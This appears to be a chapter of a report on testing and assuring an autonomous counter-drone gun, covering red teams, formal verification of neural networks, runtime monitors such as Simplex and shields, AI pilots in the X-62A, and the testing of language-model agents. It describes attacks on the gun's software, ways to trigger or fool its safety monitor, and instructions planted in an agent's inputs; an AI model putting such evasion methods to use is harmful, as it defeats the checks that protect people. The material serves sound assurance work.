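A red team is a group of testers who play the enemy. They might try to get a drone past the gun, make the gun fire at something harmless, or use up its ammunition. A decoy that looks like a drone to the gun's sensors can draw its fire. Jamming overwhelms a sensor or radio link with noise, while false signals give the gun plausible but wrong information. A manipulated image contains a pattern that makes recognition software misclassify an object a person would still identify easily.

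Strong jamming is fairly easy to detect, so the specification can require the gun to hold fire and alert the officer. Subtler interference is harder to handle. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) looks for errors in a drone's sensor data that its monitoring software accepts as normal but that seriously disrupt its mission. Testers who tried only strong jamming would confirm that the alarm works but miss errors too small to set it off.

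A learning program can also act as the attacker. It might change a simulated decoy's shape and path thousands of times until the gun fires at it. This search resembles adaptive stress testing, but penalising unlikely events no longer makes sense because an attacker can cause them on purpose. Testers could instead penalise tricks that would be expensive or difficult for the attacker. Human red teams remain valuable because they can think of attacks that the simulator doesn't include, such as one during the officers' shift change.

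Suppose a red team makes 50 different attempts and none succeeds. If those attempts were a random sample of future attacks, the zero-failure bound would put the share that succeed below 6 per cent. But enemies don't choose their attacks at random. If 1 in 1,000 possible tricks works, a red team that tries 50 has only a 5 per cent chance of finding one that does. An enemy who obtains a similar gun and tries 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and can then use it in every attack. The Department of Defense acknowledges that a test's assumptions about adversaries may not fully represent real threats.

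More attempts would help, but testers can also learn more from each attempt by giving the red team the gun's software, its sensor recordings and several weeks to prepare. Most enemies would have less help than this, so if the team still fails, its failure is stronger evidence that the gun can withstand attack than a failure by people who know nothing about it. Testers should also record how many people, how much time and how much money a successful attack took, because one that took two people three days and a few hundred dollars is much more alarming than one that took a laboratory a year.

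When a red team succeeds, the developers may fix only the exact trick it used. Testers should therefore try variations on that trick and bring in a second team that hasn't worked with the developers. Sometimes changing the design is a better fix. If the gun needs both a camera and a radar to confirm a drone, a manipulated image alone should no longer make it fire at a harmless object. But an attacker may then find it easier to hide a real drone, because fooling either sensor would be enough. The red team therefore has to test for both kinds of error again.

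Enemies will keep learning after the gun enters service. The department recommends that red teams keep attacking fielded systems and that operators monitor them continuously, partly because many serious failures are too rare to appear in earlier tests.

The US armed services have no common standard for how much adversarial testing is enough. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, reports that each service chooses its own sample sizes and adversarial scenarios, even at comparable levels of risk. One service is therefore not obliged to accept another's results. Courtney recommends making adversarial security testing part of operational testing. Until a common standard exists, the authority should choose the red team and set its budget, time and access to the gun before the test begins, so that the manufacturer can't pass by picking a weak team.

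## Proving properties mathematically

A red team that has failed 50 times may still succeed on its next attempt. A mathematical proof can rule out every attempt of a given kind, because it covers all inputs in a stated range, including those nobody has thought of. Formal verification means proving that a model of a system, or its code, has a particular property across that range.

Suppose the gun must never point lower than 10 degrees above the horizon. The programmers add a rule that if the aiming software requests an angle below 10 degrees, the gun uses 10 degrees instead. Every requested angle is either below 10 degrees, in which case the gun uses 10, or already at least 10, so the gun never points too low. Testing 1,000 angles would check only those 1,000, but this argument covers every possible request, including invalid ones such as minus 4,000 degrees.

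The proof is correct, but it covers only numbers. Computers also have a special value, "not a number", which a program can produce by dividing zero by zero. Any comparison with this value counts as false, so the computer would not treat it as below 10 and would pass it on to the motors. The programmers can fix this by reversing the rule, so that the gun uses the requested angle only if it is at least 10 degrees.

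### Model checking

The part of the gun that decides when to fire has a limited number of states, so a computer can examine them all. Suppose it has five modes: off, watching, aiming, firing and stopped. It also records whether the target is a confirmed drone, whether it is in the zone, whether an abort order is in force, and whether crewed aircraft are near (yes, no or unknown). That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 120 states.

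A model checker is a program that begins with the starting state, lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and continues until it finds no new ones. Along the way it checks the requirements, which engineers can enter in temporal logic. If the gun can break one, the checker prints the steps that lead there. For example, it might find this sequence:

1. The gun destroys a drone and stops firing.
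2. Before it chooses another target, the officer gives an abort order.
3. The computer deletes its data on the destroyed drone and, by mistake, the abort order as well.
4. The gun selects a second drone and fires.

The pass criterion for the abort rule required 1,000 abort orders during live bursts. That test would never reveal this fault, which occurs only when an abort order arrives between bursts.

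The number of states grows quickly. If the gun follows eight drones, and each may or may not be confirmed and may or may not be in the zone, the 120 states become about two million. A timer that counts half a second in milliseconds raises the total to nearly a billion. Model checkers can often handle such numbers by processing large groups of states together. Exact positions have too many possible values, so engineers replace them with simple facts such as "in the zone". This can hide a fault, for example if a drone hovers on the boundary and two parts of the software place it on different sides. The code may also differ from the model, so engineers sometimes prove properties of the code itself.

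### Bounding a neural network

The software that identifies targets is a neural network, which has no short list of states. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, and people can't tell by reading them what a large network will do.

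Engineers can still prove some properties of a network. The one they study most is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For a network f, an image x₀ and a maximum change ε, the definition is:

`f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε`

Researchers often use images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. If each value may rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. Nobody could test them all, but a verifier can sometimes prove that the network gives them all the same answer.

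It does this by calculating limits on what each node can produce, layer by layer. This is bound propagation. Take a toy network that looks at an image of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness from 0 to 1:

`a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)`

`b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)`

`score = a + b`

The gun fires if the score exceeds 0.3. In a recorded image of grey haze, both pixels are 0.5 and the score is 0. Could the gun fire if each pixel changed by up to 0.1?

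Each pixel now lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so they differ by at most 0.2. Therefore a and b are each at most 0.2, and the score is at most 0.4. This limit is above 0.3, so it doesn't settle the question. The limit is too high because it adds the largest a to the largest b, although a is positive only when the first pixel is brighter and b only when the second is.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and recalculates the limits in each. If the first pixel is at least as bright as the second, b is 0 and the score is at most 0.2. If the second is at least as bright, a is 0 and the score is again at most 0.2. Every image belongs to one of these cases, so the gun never fires. If the pixels could change by 0.2, the limit in each case would be 0.4, and the verifier would find a counterexample, an image with pixels of 0.7 and 0.3 that makes the gun fire.

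Better verifiers track how each node depends on the input. For changes of up to 0.1, a is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2, and b is never more than (x₂ − x₁ + 0.2)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x₁ and x₂ cancel out, which shows that a + b is never more than 0.2 without splitting the problem into cases. In large networks even these limits are often too loose, and the verifier has to split the problem into up to 2^n cases for n ReLU nodes.

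### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), specialised verifiers could previously handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft when to turn. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, and each node can be active or inactive, which gives 2^300 possible combinations, a 91-digit number.

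Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample to the property. It lets some nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule, corrects them one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If it rules out every possibility without finding a counterexample, the property holds. They proved, among other things, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report it when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

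Those proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The verifiers proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the method is also a good way to find faults.

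The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives some of its results. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly the weights.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
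| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the proofs about it cover much less. An ACAS Xu proof can cover every situation in which another aircraft is far away, while a VGGNet-16 proof covers slight changes to one photograph. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to prove things about, because the vision transformers are tiny but their internal calculations are harder to bound than those of a plain ReLU network.

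In the benchmark closest to the gun's camera, the task is to determine whether a simplified object detector still finds the same object after small changes to the image. The winner solved 66 of the 72 problems.

Networks that are easier to verify may be less accurate. One set of problems used six networks that researchers had trained specifically to make proofs possible. Four of them sorted small images into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and birds. One of these four, trained for changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, classified 84 per cent of images correctly, and the verifier proved its answer robust for 66 per cent. A version trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified only 57 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35 per cent. A gun that identified only 57 per cent of objects correctly would be useless, even if its answers were proved robust.

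Verifiers are software, and they have bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, for at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. They could not check some claims. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner solved. The designers of that benchmark had removed images with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ACT ten times on other problems. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

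### What a proof can't cover at the gun

Engineers can prove that the gun never fires at a target whose position, as measured by its own sensors, is outside its zone. A position is three numbers and the zone is a set of limits on them, so a small monitor that blocks any shot outside those limits is probably the easiest part of the gun to verify. But if the radar's measurement is wrong by 300 metres, the gun can fire at something outside the zone without violating the proven property.

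Nobody can prove in the same way that the object in the camera image is a drone, because no formula defines which images show one. Local robustness avoids the problem by starting with a recorded image and checking only whether the network gives the same answer on similar images. If the network mistakes a recorded glider for a drone, the proof will show that it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

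"Similar" also has a narrow meaning here. When a glider banks, many pixels change by far more than a few brightness levels. Some benchmarks in the competition are meant to cover more realistic changes. One deals with camera movements, but these can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another joins the network under test to a second network that generates road scenes with a car at a chosen distance. A proof about the pair covers every scene the generator can produce from the stated inputs, but those scenes may not include glare on a wet road.

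Even if engineers had a proof for every image of the 73,000 harmless tracks that the base records in a year, the proofs wouldn't show that the gun fires at no more than 1 in 7.3 million harmless tracks, because a new kind of glider could look different from all those images. Proofs are more useful for the gun's other errors. The specification allots three of every ten permitted wrongful engagements to firing too early or too long, and a proof about the decision logic can rule out most of the software faults that cause these errors. The other seven are for mistaken identification, for which the authority still needs trials.

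### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend proofs to the physical world by describing that world mathematically as well. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. A larger group set out a broader version, which Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe as a family of approaches with three parts:

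- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. For the gun, it would cover how aircraft, birds and drones move, what the sensors register and where the rounds fall.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, such as at most one wrongful engagement in 100 years.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

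Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to supply evidence of this strength before anyone uses their systems.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, singles out two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world, where accidents happen. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to look for design errors in the computer that helped it land, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

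Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models. To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine can't make anything harmful, engineers would have to predict what any sequence might do in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called the biology that such proofs require "so wildly past the state of the art" that he had trouble describing it.

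Another objection is that a buyer who has a valid proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether the machine that arrives matches the proof in every wire and chip.

Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that Dickson had misread the proposal. Martínez Suñé points out that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Omohundro answered that engineers don't have to verify the systems they already have, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He is mainly interested in protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI.

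The reply about probability is fair, and it suits the gun because the gun's harm limit is a rate. But a proven rate, like an estimate from importance sampling, can be wrong if the model assumes the wrong mix of traffic. Omohundro's answer works well for the decision logic, which engineers can keep simple, but it doesn't help with identification because they can't redesign gliders or birds.

Monitoring these systems in use seems worthwhile even when there is a proof. A proof that depends on a world model is valid only while the model fits the world, and monitoring can reveal when it no longer does. One commenter on the co-author's reply welcomed monitoring but thought it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, which seems too harsh.

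### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing part of the idea in a programme with £59 million in funding, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, and will end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

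In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI had improved faster than expected. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into the tools, and later cancelled a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

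The first applications will now be in cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. DARPA's HACMS programme is a good precedent. Its red teams spent a long time attacking systems that contained formally verified components, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. The systems included a helicopter that carried people, and the verified components withstood the attacks.

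ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to its critics. Still, the programme has moved towards the kind of work that even Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports. Proving things about software is much easier than proving things about the sky over an air base, because engineers can write down exactly what a program does. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature, and some earlier projects on them continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. So far, though, the programme has not shown that anyone can build a world model good enough for an autonomous weapon.

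### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about software have long been rare because they take so much skilled work, and the effort grows quickly with the size of the program. AI systems can now do much of that work. They write proofs in a formal language, and a small, trusted program checks each step. Engineers don't have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any proof with a gap.

AI can also write the verification software. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition without a penalty. But users still have to trust Vibecheck, since a hidden bug could lead it to report a false proof.

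For the gun, the main gain would be speed. Each software update starts without a record of flawless tracks, but an AI system could redo the proofs about the decision logic, perhaps overnight. The authority could also obtain proofs about parts it would previously have only tested, such as the code that passes messages between the radar and the fire-control computer.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't correct a bad requirement. A gun that paused for a hundredth of a second and went on shooting satisfied the first version of the abort rule. An AI system could prove that the gun obeys that version, and the checker would accept the proof. A proof can also rest on an unjustified assumption. For example, it might depend on the radar never being wrong by more than 20 metres, a figure that somebody entered because it made the proof work.

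Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, and she wants people to focus their checking there. Her programme funds tools to help them find hidden assumptions and missing cases. Such a tool might reveal that a specification doesn't cover the radar losing power, but the authority would have to decide what the gun should do then. In her plan, she also accepts one of Dickson's points, that people need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in front of them.

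An AI system also cannot deduce how inaccurate the radar is in heavy rain, or how often gliders cross the base at dusk. Someone has to measure both at the base, and again when the radar or the traffic changes.

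## Enforcing limits while the system runs

Engineers who can't prove that a neural network always picks the right target may still be able to prove that a much smaller program will block some of the wrong ones. Runtime assurance means placing such a program between an untrusted controller and the machine it controls. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that repeats for as long as the system runs:

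1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would lead.
3. If the system would stay within its limits, a switch lets the action through unchanged.
4. If it would not, the switch substitutes an action from a fallback, usually a simple controller that engineers have verified.

When the gun's software at the air base proposes to fire at a track, the monitor checks that the target is in the zone, that no abort order is in force and that the barrel points somewhere safe. If any check fails, the gun does not fire.

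The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller produces its proposals, so engineers can replace the identification software every month without repeating the proof about the monitor. But the proof covers only the limits the monitor enforces, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### Intervening early enough

A monitor has to check whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action. If it waited until the system reached the limit, it would act too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but braking, its fallback, can no longer prevent the crash.

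The rule that the gun must never point lower than 10 degrees above the horizon raises this problem. The earlier proof showed that the software never requests a lower angle, but a heavy barrel keeps moving after the motors begin to brake. It needs this much room to stop:

`stopping angle = speed² / (2 × braking rate)`

If the barrel is swinging down at 60 degrees per second and the motors can slow it by 300 degrees per second each second, it needs 6 degrees to stop. To keep the barrel from dropping below 10 degrees, the monitor must therefore start braking at 16 degrees. If the monitor waited until 10, the barrel would dip to 4.

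Engineers can work out all the safe states of a simple machine in advance. If the machine is too complicated for that, the monitor can simulate the fallback as the system runs, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Engineers add safety margins to compensate, which makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing designs as overly conservative and says those designs can, in principle, still allow violations.

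The designers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. If they return it as soon as the danger clears, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers. The gun's abort rule avoids this by keeping the gun stopped until an officer reactivates it.

### Simplex and the aircraft standard

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try new controllers on safety-critical systems and update software while a system ran. The fallback can be far less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the more capable learned controller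 can act only when the monitor allows it.

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets requirements for an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and allows a person to act as the recovery function. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. A manufacturer could then use a car component that lacks the usual aviation paperwork, or upgrade the untrusted function after certification with little new approval. The trusted parts must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

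The standard concerns aircraft, so an authority buying a gun could borrow its structure but would have to set its own limits.

### Shields for learned controllers

When the main controller is learned, engineers often call the monitor a shield. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as enforcing temporal logic rules by watching for unsafe actions or correcting them. A shield for the gun could contain the firing and abort rules. At each moment, it would remove every action that would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable. If the gun is still firing 0.4 seconds after an abort order and needs 0.1 seconds to stop, stopping is the only action left. A model checker can prove that the shield never runs out of permitted actions.

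Engineers also use shields during reinforcement learning, because some actions a network tries would be disastrous on real hardware. But a network trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks, and may keep proposing them. Testers should therefore record how often the shield intervenes. A gun whose shield blocks 50 shots a day has poor identification software, even if it has never fired at the wrong target.

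### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn above Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. On the F-16 it can make only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and then pull up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and reports that more than 600 of the jets carry it. Flying into the ground had caused 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision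 Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

That is a very good record for a monitor whose job is to save people who would otherwise die, but it still implies a miss rate of about 1 in 50. The testing also took a lot of work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported one campaign of 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. If all the recoveries had worked and had been a fair sample of real emergencies, the zero-failure bound would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 530.

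The developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. Pilots can switch it off, and one said they would probably do so after a single false pull-up. In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

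Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is sensible in a jet because a pilot is normally flying it, but the same rule would be dangerous on a gun that fires without anyone's approval. A failure of the gun's monitor has to block every shot.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software, including AI pilots. Its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The team left this system unchanged when it installed AI. Bill Gray, the Air Force test pilot school's chief test pilot, described handing the jet to "completely unproven robots" but said no flight had been riskier than normal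 F-16 flying.

AI agents first flew the jet in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that, because of the safety trips, a team could update its agents and fly them again within hours. Edwards Air Force Base reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the AI fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The people supervising it never had to take over in the flights leading up to the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. That is encouraging about the AI, but it also means those flights hardly tested the human part of the fallback.

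Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a more direct test of a limiter. Their software, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching between them:

`command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command`

λ is almost 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 as it runs out of room to recover. In September 2024 pilots flew the X-62A with Guardrails and tried to break its limits, for example by climbing through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and diving through a floor of 18,700 feet. Guardrails passed all 14 tests. In one, the force on the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond.

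By the zero-failure bound, 14 passes show only that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent. A person was also flying the aircraft, rather than a learned controller. The closest result for a learned controller is in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which kept a neural network within similar limits in a simulation of the X-62A. Blending could also help the gun aim smoothly, but it can't be used for the decision to fire, because the gun either fires or doesn't.

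The flights have since become more ambitious. In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a parallel programme tested protocols for keeping autonomous systems within limits set by an operator. AI now also flies converted standard F-16s, which, unlike the drone gun, have a pilot on board who can return to human control by flipping a switch (DARPA, 2026).

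### Limits of place and time

Guardrails also enforced a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area that commanders intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator.

The gun doesn't move, so its geographic limits concern where the target is and where the rounds will land. Engineers can calculate the safe firing directions in advance, with an allowance for wind. A loitering munition such as the Harpy is harder to confine because its position has to be tracked, and an enemy may jam satellite navigation. If the position estimate from its other sensors drifts by up to one kilometre an hour, then after two hours without a satellite signal the monitor would have to keep the munition two kilometres inside the boundary. The munition also can't stop in mid-air. It can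 circle while its fuel lasts, but it then needs somewhere to come down without hurting anyone.

The gun's 12-hour timer has to keep its count through a restart. Otherwise, a gun that reboots after 11 hours could run for another 12 without a review. The limit also does little good if the officer reactivates the gun without checking what has changed, because the gun would then encounter as many harmless tracks in a year as it would with no timer.

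### The drone gun with a second barrier

Suppose the authority gives the monitor its own radar, separate from the sensors that the identification software uses. The monitor allows a shot only if this radar shows a small object with spinning propellers. A wrongful engagement through mistaken identification now takes two errors:

`rate of wrongful engagement = classifier's error rate × share of those errors that the monitor misses`

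The classifier is the software that identifies tracks. With a better monitor, it can make more errors without the gun exceeding its harm limit.

| Classifier errors that the monitor misses | Classifier may err once in | Flawless tracks needed | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no monitor) | 7.3 million tracks | 21.9 million | 300 years |
| 1 in 10 | 730,000 tracks | 2.2 million | 30 years |
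| 1 in 1,000 | 7,300 tracks | 21,900 | 110 days |

The last row depends on the monitor catching almost everything that fools the classifier. If the same tracks tend to fool both, the second row may be more accurate, and the test would then take 100 times as long.

The authority also has to test the monitor's miss rate. To show that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of the classifier's errors, testers need about 3,000 errors, and the monitor must block them all. A classifier that errs once in 7,300 tracks makes ten errors a year at one site, so collecting 3,000 from ordinary traffic would take 300 years. If the monitor may miss 1 in 10, testers need only 30 errors, but the classifier paired with it errs on average once in 730,000 tracks, so the test still takes 21.9 million tracks, the same as in the first case.

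A second barrier therefore shortens the test only if testers can produce classifier errors faster than ordinary traffic does. Stress testing and red teams can produce thousands of them, but the result is reliable only to the extent that those errors resemble the ones that would occur over the base.

Testers could get results more quickly by disconnecting the gun and sending the monitor a request to fire at every harmless track. This would give them 3,000 results in 15 days, but mostly for ordinary tracks that the classifier gets right anyway. A monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 ordinary tracks might miss every one of the 1 in 7,300 that fool the classifier. It would then stop none of the classifier's errors, and the gun would attack ten harmless objects a year.

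### Shared blind spots

The classifier and the monitor can fail together for many reasons. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory among the things a safety case for a Simplex system must examine. For example, a monitor that took its positions from the main radar would share that radar's errors.

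Installing two copies of the same component doesn't help against a design fault. According to *GURU*, the main concern of this kind in nuclear plants is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for systems with learned components. Even then, heavy rain could degrade both the gun's camera and the monitor's radar. Two teams may also share a mistaken belief, such as that nobody flies model aircraft near the base. A propeller-driven model would then look like a drone to the camera and also pass the monitor's checks.

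### Harms that no simple limit describes

A monitor can check an angle, a time or a position, but it has no comparable measurement for whether a person is surrendering or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The Department of Defense counts defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time among the significant challenges of runtime assurance.

Computer networks raise the same difficulty. A monitor can stop a cyber-defence system from disconnecting any server on a hospital's list, but the hospital still loses those servers if the system disconnects an unlisted router they depend on. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* proposes a gate that assesses whether an AI agent's change to a cloud system makes sense before it takes effect, but acknowledges that this assessment is still probabilistic.

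*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors also focus on immediate risks such as collisions rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Similarly, the gun's monitor could approve every shot at a swarm of cheap bait drones and leave no ammunition for the one carrying explosives. A rule that keeps some rounds in reserve would help, although the right number depends on what the attackers send next.

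When a monitor can't detect a specific harm, the best option is sometimes a broader limit that it can enforce. For example, a monitor that can't recognise surrender can still enforce a ban on firing at people.

### When stopping is not safe

Runtime assurance works best when a machine has a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, and an aircraft can circle. On a test range, the gun can safely hold its fire because the drones belong to the testers. During a real attack, holding fire leaves the people on the base undefended.

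Even rare false alarms by the monitor can use up most of the gun's permitted failures. To meet the suggested requirement of stopping every drone in 90 of 100 attacks, a gun facing groups of eight has to stop each drone with a probability of 98.7 per cent, if failures are independent. If the monitor wrongly blocks the gun from stopping 1 drone in 100, the gun can miss only about 3 in 1,000 for all other reasons combined.

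Attackers can also trigger the fallback on purpose. They might jam the monitor's radar, or build a winged drone that switches off its motor and glides the last few hundred metres. With no spinning propeller to detect, the monitor would block the shot.

An officer under attack may want to switch the monitor off, as pilots can with Auto GCAS. If the classifier errs once in 7,300 tracks, the gun would use up its yearly allowance of wrongful engagements in about nine hours without the monitor. Switching it off may be right in a desperate situation, but the authority should decide beforehand who can do so and for how long.

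Designers can reduce the problem by making the gun lose its abilities in stages. If the monitor's radar fails, the gun might fire only within a low strip over the runway while air traffic control keeps aircraft away. The base could meanwhile sound the shelter alarm, jam the drones' radio links and call a human gunner. Each stage is a separate mode that needs its own requirements and tests. The specification should also limit how long the monitor may leave the base undefended, perhaps to one hour a month.

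## Testing agents built on language models

The drone gun repeatedly makes one kind of decision, whether to fire at an incoming track. Testers can count those decisions, and a small monitor can block some of the bad ones. An agent built on a language model instead carries out long tasks made up of many different steps, which makes most of the methods described so far hard to apply.

Suppose the base adds an agent to prepare the review an officer carries out every 12 hours before reactivating the gun. The agent collects flight plans, weather forecasts and intelligence reports, checks them against one another, and writes a briefing that recommends where and when the gun may fire. The agent doesn't control the gun, but if its briefing leaves out Sunday's air show, an officer who relies on it will activate the gun while many light aircraft are overhead.

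### What testers have to examine

The test now covers the agent's whole sequence of steps, which engineers call a trajectory. The agent might produce a correct briefing from yesterday's flight plans because they happened to match today's. A tester who checks only the briefing would pass the agent, which would then fail on the first day the plans changed.

The agent also picks its sources and tools as it works. It may skip the weather service on a clear day or query a neighbouring base on a busy one, so testers can't list its inputs in advance. Some inputs may contain instructions planted by an attacker, which a language model can follow as if they came from its user.

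Memory can change how the agent behaves after it has passed its tests, even if nobody changes the software. For example, if it noted in November that a gliding club had closed for the winter, it may still leave the club's gliders out of its briefings in April. Even with the same memory and data, it may write a different briefing each time, so a single successful run is weak evidence.

### How small errors compound

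Suppose each briefing takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, and any wrong step spoils the briefing. If errors are independent, the chance of a sound briefing is:

`(1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.82`

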